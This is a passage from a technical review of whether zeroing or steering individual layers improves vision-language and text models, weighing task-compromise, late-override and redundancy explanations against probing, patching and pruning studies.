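The largest test of whether such methods generalise used text-only models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies each used only a handful of models.

One of the methods was DoLa, which did best on VILA-U's yes/no questions. On the strictest measure from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the first Llama 7B model's score from 0.26 to 0.32 and Pythia's from 0.23 to 0.26. Of the other eight models, five scored the same and three scored worse, even with the best settings Da Silva and colleagues could find. DoLa's developers had reported results only for the first Llama family.

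The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are closer to single-layer edits. Each compresses a set of worked examples, such as pairs of English and French words, into one vector. Inserting that vector at a single layer should let the model perform the task without seeing the examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer on 11 tasks and compared the best result with the model's score with five examples in the prompt.

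| Method | Cases reaching at least half of the five-example score | Cases reaching at least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures are biased upward because the researchers picked the best layer using the same results they reported. The range of layers that worked varied widely across models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, number of attention heads and other features but found no clear explanation, apart from unusual behaviour in one Gemma model. Size may help in some cases, since task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters.

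None of these methods zeroes attention, and none of the models processes images. But the study shows how misleading success in two or three models can be, and TaLo's published gains come from three models.

### Which models researchers have tested

The three models with TaLo scores are Qwen2-VL-2B, an 8B version of LLaVA-Next and InternVL2-26B. Liu and colleagues also ran layer sweeps on InternVL2-40B but report no TaLo scores for it. The released models that Hegde and colleagues compared have between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, and most have about 7 billion. The InternVL2 models are therefore the only VLMs with more than 8 billion parameters in which either group zeroed layers. Because the three TaLo models differ in family as well as size, their results cannot show whether larger models gain more or less from the edit.

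Outsiders cannot make these edits in closed models, whose weights are private. Zeroing or steering a layer requires changing values while the model runs, but a public interface normally accepts only a prompt and returns only text, sometimes with a few token probabilities. Outsiders can't use it to run a layer sweep, measure attention to the image, or collect the activations needed to fit a rotation. Da Silva and colleagues limited their study to open models for this reason. A closed model's developer could run the same experiments internally. Results from open-weight models are a poor basis for predicting which layer would matter in a closed one, because the open models differ from one another.

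## Why switching off part of a model could improve its answers

Training adjusts every layer to reduce the model's errors, so we would not expect removing one layer's contribution to help. When it appears to help, there are three general explanations. Training may leave a layer as a compromise between many tasks, so that it hurts some of them. Late layers may override what the picture shows with what the model learned to expect from text. Or the layer may be largely redundant, so that removing it does little harm and the apparent gains come from chance or a shift in answer bias.

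| Explanation | Where edits should help | What should happen on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise between tasks | At different layers for different tasks | The gain persists, and some other tasks get worse |
| Late override | In late layers, on pictures that defy expectations | The gain persists on unusual pictures but not on ordinary ones |
| Redundancy, chance and bias | At scattered layers that change from sample to sample | The gain shrinks, or a constant added to the scores matches it |

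Researchers have also proposed mechanisms for particular cases, including attention that does not depend on the question, text that interferes with counting, and errors from image codebooks.

### Layers as compromises between tasks

Liu and colleagues conjecture that training on many kinds of data pushes each layer towards a setting that is good on average but not ideal for any one task. If so, an interfering layer carries features that usually help but act as noise on the current task.

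A toy case shows when zeroing would help. Let a be a single number that a layer adds to the stream, and suppose that task A works best with a = 3 and task B with a = −1. If each task's loss is the squared distance from its best value, training on both equally minimises

(a − 3)² + (a + 1)²

The minimum is at a = 1, where each task has a loss of 4. Setting a to 0 lowers B's loss to 1 and raises A's to 9. Zeroing helps a task only when zero is closer to the task's best value than the compromise is. If B's best value were 2, the tasks would still disagree, but training would settle on 2.5, and zeroing would raise B's loss from 0.25 to 4.

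Real attention is also more flexible than a single number because its output depends on the input. A layer can process a geometry diagram differently from a map, so training forces a compromise only where the layer cannot treat the two differently.

Liu and colleagues propose this hypothesis but do not test it. They found that different layers interfere with mathematics and instance reasoning, which fits the hypothesis but would also fit any other account in which the two tasks use different layers. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on one task alone and repeat the layer sweep. If the layer was a compromise, that training should remove most of the benefit of zeroing it.

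An experiment by Palacios and colleagues provides indirect evidence. They applied visual instruction tuning to only some of the decoder layers and left the others as they were after text pretraining. Tuning layers 6–16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 98.9% of the fully tuned model's performance, while tuning all the other layers gave 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, tuning layers 8–25 gave 100.4% and tuning the rest gave 98.0%. If tuning on a mixture of visual tasks had turned the outer layers into a harmful compromise, leaving them untuned should have improved the results. On average it made almost no difference, although an average over some 20 benchmarks could hide gains on single tasks. Harmful compromises could also date from text pretraining or lie in the middle layers.

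### Late layers and the expected answer

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied pictures that defy expectations, such as an ostrich edited to have three legs. Each edited picture has a normal counterpart, and the model is asked the same question about both. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones.

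To find out what the model represented at each layer, they trained a small classifier per layer to predict a count from one to nine from the vector of the prompt's last token. They then examined the wrong answers that matched the expected count. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model, and 62.5% for the 7B model, the classifier at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% before the expected count became more probable. This criterion is generous because a single layer was enough, although its classifier had to be more than 90% accurate on separate examples. In the other half of the 3B model's cases, the correct count never had a clear lead.

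A second measurement compares changes inside the model with changes in its output. For example, replacing the normal picture with the edited one might move a classifier's preference for "3" over "2" from −4 to +1, but the model's own preference only from −6.0 to −5.5. The classifier then detects "3" inside the model, although the model still prefers to answer "2". In layers 12–23 of the 3B model, the size of the internal change hardly predicted the size of the output change (a slope of 0.12). In layers 24–35, the slope was 0.88. The 7B model and a version of LLaVA also had a strong link only in their later layers, starting between 59% and 77% of the way through.

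Zhou and colleagues then used activation patching to test cause and effect in the 3B model, replacing the last token's vector for the normal picture with the one for the edited picture. Replacing it at the input to layer 27, counting from 0, moved the output by 0.067 logits towards the edited count. Replacing it just after that layer's attention step moved the output by 0.227 logits, and the layer's MLP added nothing.

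These results support part of the override explanation, since the correct count is often available before the expected one replaces it. But they do not imply that zeroing a late layer would help. Layer 27's attention carries evidence for the count in the picture, so removing it would probably make the model even less sensitive to the extra leg. Some other component must push the model towards the familiar count, and Zhou and colleagues did not switch off any layers to find it. Another possible reason for the weak effect of earlier replacements is that the later layers could still get information about the normal picture from the other tokens and overwrite the replaced vector.

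They also fine-tuned the 3B model on pairs of this kind, which raised its accuracy on the analysed pictures from 11.6% to 65.2%, and then copied blocks of the tuned layers into the original model. Copying only the middle layers gave 24.3%. Accuracy improved most as the copied block grew to cover the last 14 to 20 layers. Late layers therefore matter for the correction, but the tuned layers compute something new, whereas zeroing a layer only removes what it computes.

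There is less evidence on ordinary benchmarks that late layers override correct answers. Palacios and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the answers to ScienceQA, MMBench, MME and POPE questions from the last token's vector. It reached roughly the full model's accuracy by layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 16 in InternVL2-8B and 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, then levelled off. If late layers often replaced correct answers, the middle-layer classifier should have beaten the full model. However, the two could still make different mistakes while having similar average accuracy.

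The layers TaLo chose do not fit the override explanation well either, because three of the four layers behind its gains on MMStar are in the first half of the network.

An edit to the late layers could also raise a multiple-choice score by changing which answer letters the model favours, without affecting what it recognises. Palacios and colleagues gave models ten-option questions in which the letter for each class changed from one question to the next. In the middle layers, up to about 90% of an example's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. In later layers this fell below 40%, as examples with the same answer letter moved together instead. Shuffling the options and repeating the test would reveal whether an edit had changed only the model's letter preferences.

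### How often the evidence is there when the answer is wrong

An edit can correct an answer by releasing information only if the model already has that information. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the model has it, using questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

The method converts each image token's vector into a ranking of the whole vocabulary at every layer. If the object is red and "red" ranks above nine of the ten other colours, the token scores 0.9. The method averages the scores of the tokens inside the object's box, and a trained classifier combines the layers' averages to detect evidence for the right answer. A second classifier detects evidence of the object itself. Together, the classifiers separated correct attributes from incorrect ones with an area under the curve (1 is perfect, 0.5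 is chance) of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Among wrong answers, the method found the evidence in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. Because the classifiers make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let m be the true share of errors where the evidence is present, and q the chance that the method finds nothing when the evidence is missing. The errors with missing evidence contribute (1 − m)q to the share where it finds nothing, so

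m ≥ 1 − (share where it finds nothing) / q

They estimated q by covering the object with noise. For LLaVA, the method found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The published bound is 77.5%, which implies a q of about 0.693, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. These bounds hold only if noise is a good approximation of missing evidence. If noise also removes clues that let the classifiers guess, such as the shape of a fire engine, the estimate of q is too high and so is the bound.

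Calling the evidence "present" is also generous, because the method is given the object's location and the correct answer, while the model has to find both. Some of the evidence may also appear too late to use. In Qwen, evidence for colours and objects becomes much clearer near the last layers, where few or no later layers remain to pass it from the image tokens to the answer. Some errors may come from the labels, which list off-white as grey and octagonal as triangular.

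To test whether the evidence was usable, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's box at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the method had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference suggests that the method measures something real. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, and some of the corrections may be luck, since changing a wrong answer at random will sometimes produce the right one. They edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly, so these percentages are not gains in accuracy.

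The experiment doesn't show what causes the failures. Evidence would go unused equally often whether a compromise layer passed it on badly or a late layer overrode it. Difficulty in finding the object is probably just part of the problem, because blurring everything around the object lowered LLaVA's error rate only from 39.2% to 36.6%.

### What passes from image to question

In LLaVA-type models, the mixing of image and text happens mostly in the middle of the decoder, as the layer-skipping experiments of Palacios and colleagues showed. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure the exchange in bits. At each layer of two LLaVA models, they averaged the image tokens' vectors and the question tokens' vectors, and divided the information about the answer into four parts:

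total = shared + image only + question only + joint

"Shared" information is in both averages, and "joint" information appears only when they are combined. In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the question-only part made up about 82% of the total across six types of GQA questions.

Wu and colleagues interpret the 82% as visual evidence translated into the question's tokens, not as a sign that late layers ignore the picture.

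They tested the idea by blocking the question's attention to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. On questions about spatial relations, the image-only part rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, which they describe as visual evidence trapped in the image tokens. But the question-only part also rose, from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. If the translation account is right, the question's tokens should have lost information about the answer, because they could no longer take anything from the image. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to compensation in later layers, but it may mean that the measure does not track visual evidence well.

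The absolute values are also hard to believe. A discrete answer would need more than eight million equally likely values to carry 23 bits, and Wu and colleagues advise caution about the size of the numbers. They put the joint part below 2% of the total in their text but at about 6% in their table. They report no accuracy scores for the blocked model, and they blocked every layer at once, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the three explanations for gains from editing a single layer.

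### Layers that a task can do without

The best evidence on redundancy in VLMs comes from removing whole layers. In *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) ranked the layers of Qwen3-VL by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. They made one ranking from 5,000 runs on mathematics prompts and another from 4,000 runs on captioning, counting and similar prompts. They removed the layers that changed their input least, always keeping the first and last, and then briefly fine-tuned the shortened model.

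The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the 4B model. The unpruned model had the same fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Nothing removed | 10% removed, mathematics ranking | 10% removed at random | 25% removed, mathematics ranking | 25% removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapask (homework mathematics) | 45.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| NuminaMath (competition mathematics) | 64.1 | 52.4 | 56.8 | 25.7 | 22.3 |
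| ScienceQA | 93.5 | 93.2 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 66.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 72.3 | 71.6 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 58.4 |
| V* (small details) | 82.2 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 82.7 | 57.6 |

Removing a quarter of the removable layers lowered the model's ScienceQA score by 1.5 points but more than halved its accuracy on both mathematics tests. Redundancy therefore depends heavily on the task, and a layer that seems useless for school science questions may be essential for mathematics.

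The ranking was less reliable than the paper's abstract suggests. When Khaki and colleagues removed 10% of the 4B model's layers, choosing the layers at random harmed mathematics performance less than using the mathematics ranking. When they removed 25%, the ranking made from non-mathematical prompts preserved mathematics performance better than the mathematics ranking in both sizes of model. One reason may be that a small change to a vector can reverse an answer. If the last two numbers in a vector are the scores for "left" and "right", a layer that turns (10, 2, 1) into (10, 1, 2) reverses the answer, even though the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.99.

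Removing layers almost never helped. Khaki and colleagues report some gains over the original model, such as 1.7 points on ScienceQA for the 2B version, but fine-tuning alone accounts for 1.3 of those points. No pruned model beats the unpruned model with the same fine-tuning by more than about half a point, which on V* is one question out of 191.

This favours the redundancy explanation over the idea that VLMs are full of harmful layers. It does not rule out a few layers that interfere, because Khaki and colleagues looked for layers that do little rather than harmful ones. They also removed the MLP along with attention, usually from several layers, and the later fine-tuning could have repaired any interference in both models.

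A shift in bias can change a model's score more if the model can often answer without much help from the image. Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Averaged over their benchmarks, between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. This could happen if the model answered "no" whenever it could not make out the picture. It would then keep every "no" it had given before, and those answers would be about as accurate as they were on the clear pictures. An edit that weakens the model's access to the image could also make it default to "no".

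### When the model has the information and when it does not

Editing the decoder cannot recover visual details that the image encoder missed. If the encoder produces identical tokens for two pictures with different correct answers, the decoder will give the same answer to both, with or without an edit, so at least one answer will be wrong. Similarly, if a model never learned to tell two minerals apart, an edit can change its guess but cannot make the guess better informed.

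LLaVA-1.6 answered 39.2% of the attribute questions wrongly. If it had the evidence for 84.4% of those errors, using that evidence perfectly would raise its accuracy by about 33 percentage points. A single edit would probably gain far less, because increasing attention to the right part of the picture corrected only a quarter of such errors. That edit also relied on human annotators to mark the object.

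A user can look for hidden information by asking about the same detail in several ways. In models with causal attention and the image placed before the question, the question's wording doesn't affect the image tokens. If one wording reliably gets the right answer, those tokens must contain the information, and a better prompt may be enough to retrieve it. If a wording fails, the information may still be there. When Zhou and colleagues changed "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal", Qwen2.5-VL-3B still gave the familiar count for most of the edited pictures, although their classifiers had often found the correct count inside the model.

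Matched pairs of normal and edited pictures would also help distinguish the explanations. If a layer overrides the picture with expectations, zeroing it should improve answers about three-legged ostriches and may worsen answers about ordinary ones. If the layer is redundant, neither set of answers should change much. A user would have to consider which kind of picture is more common, because expectations are often useful, as when tall grass hides an ostrich's legs and "two" is still the best answer.
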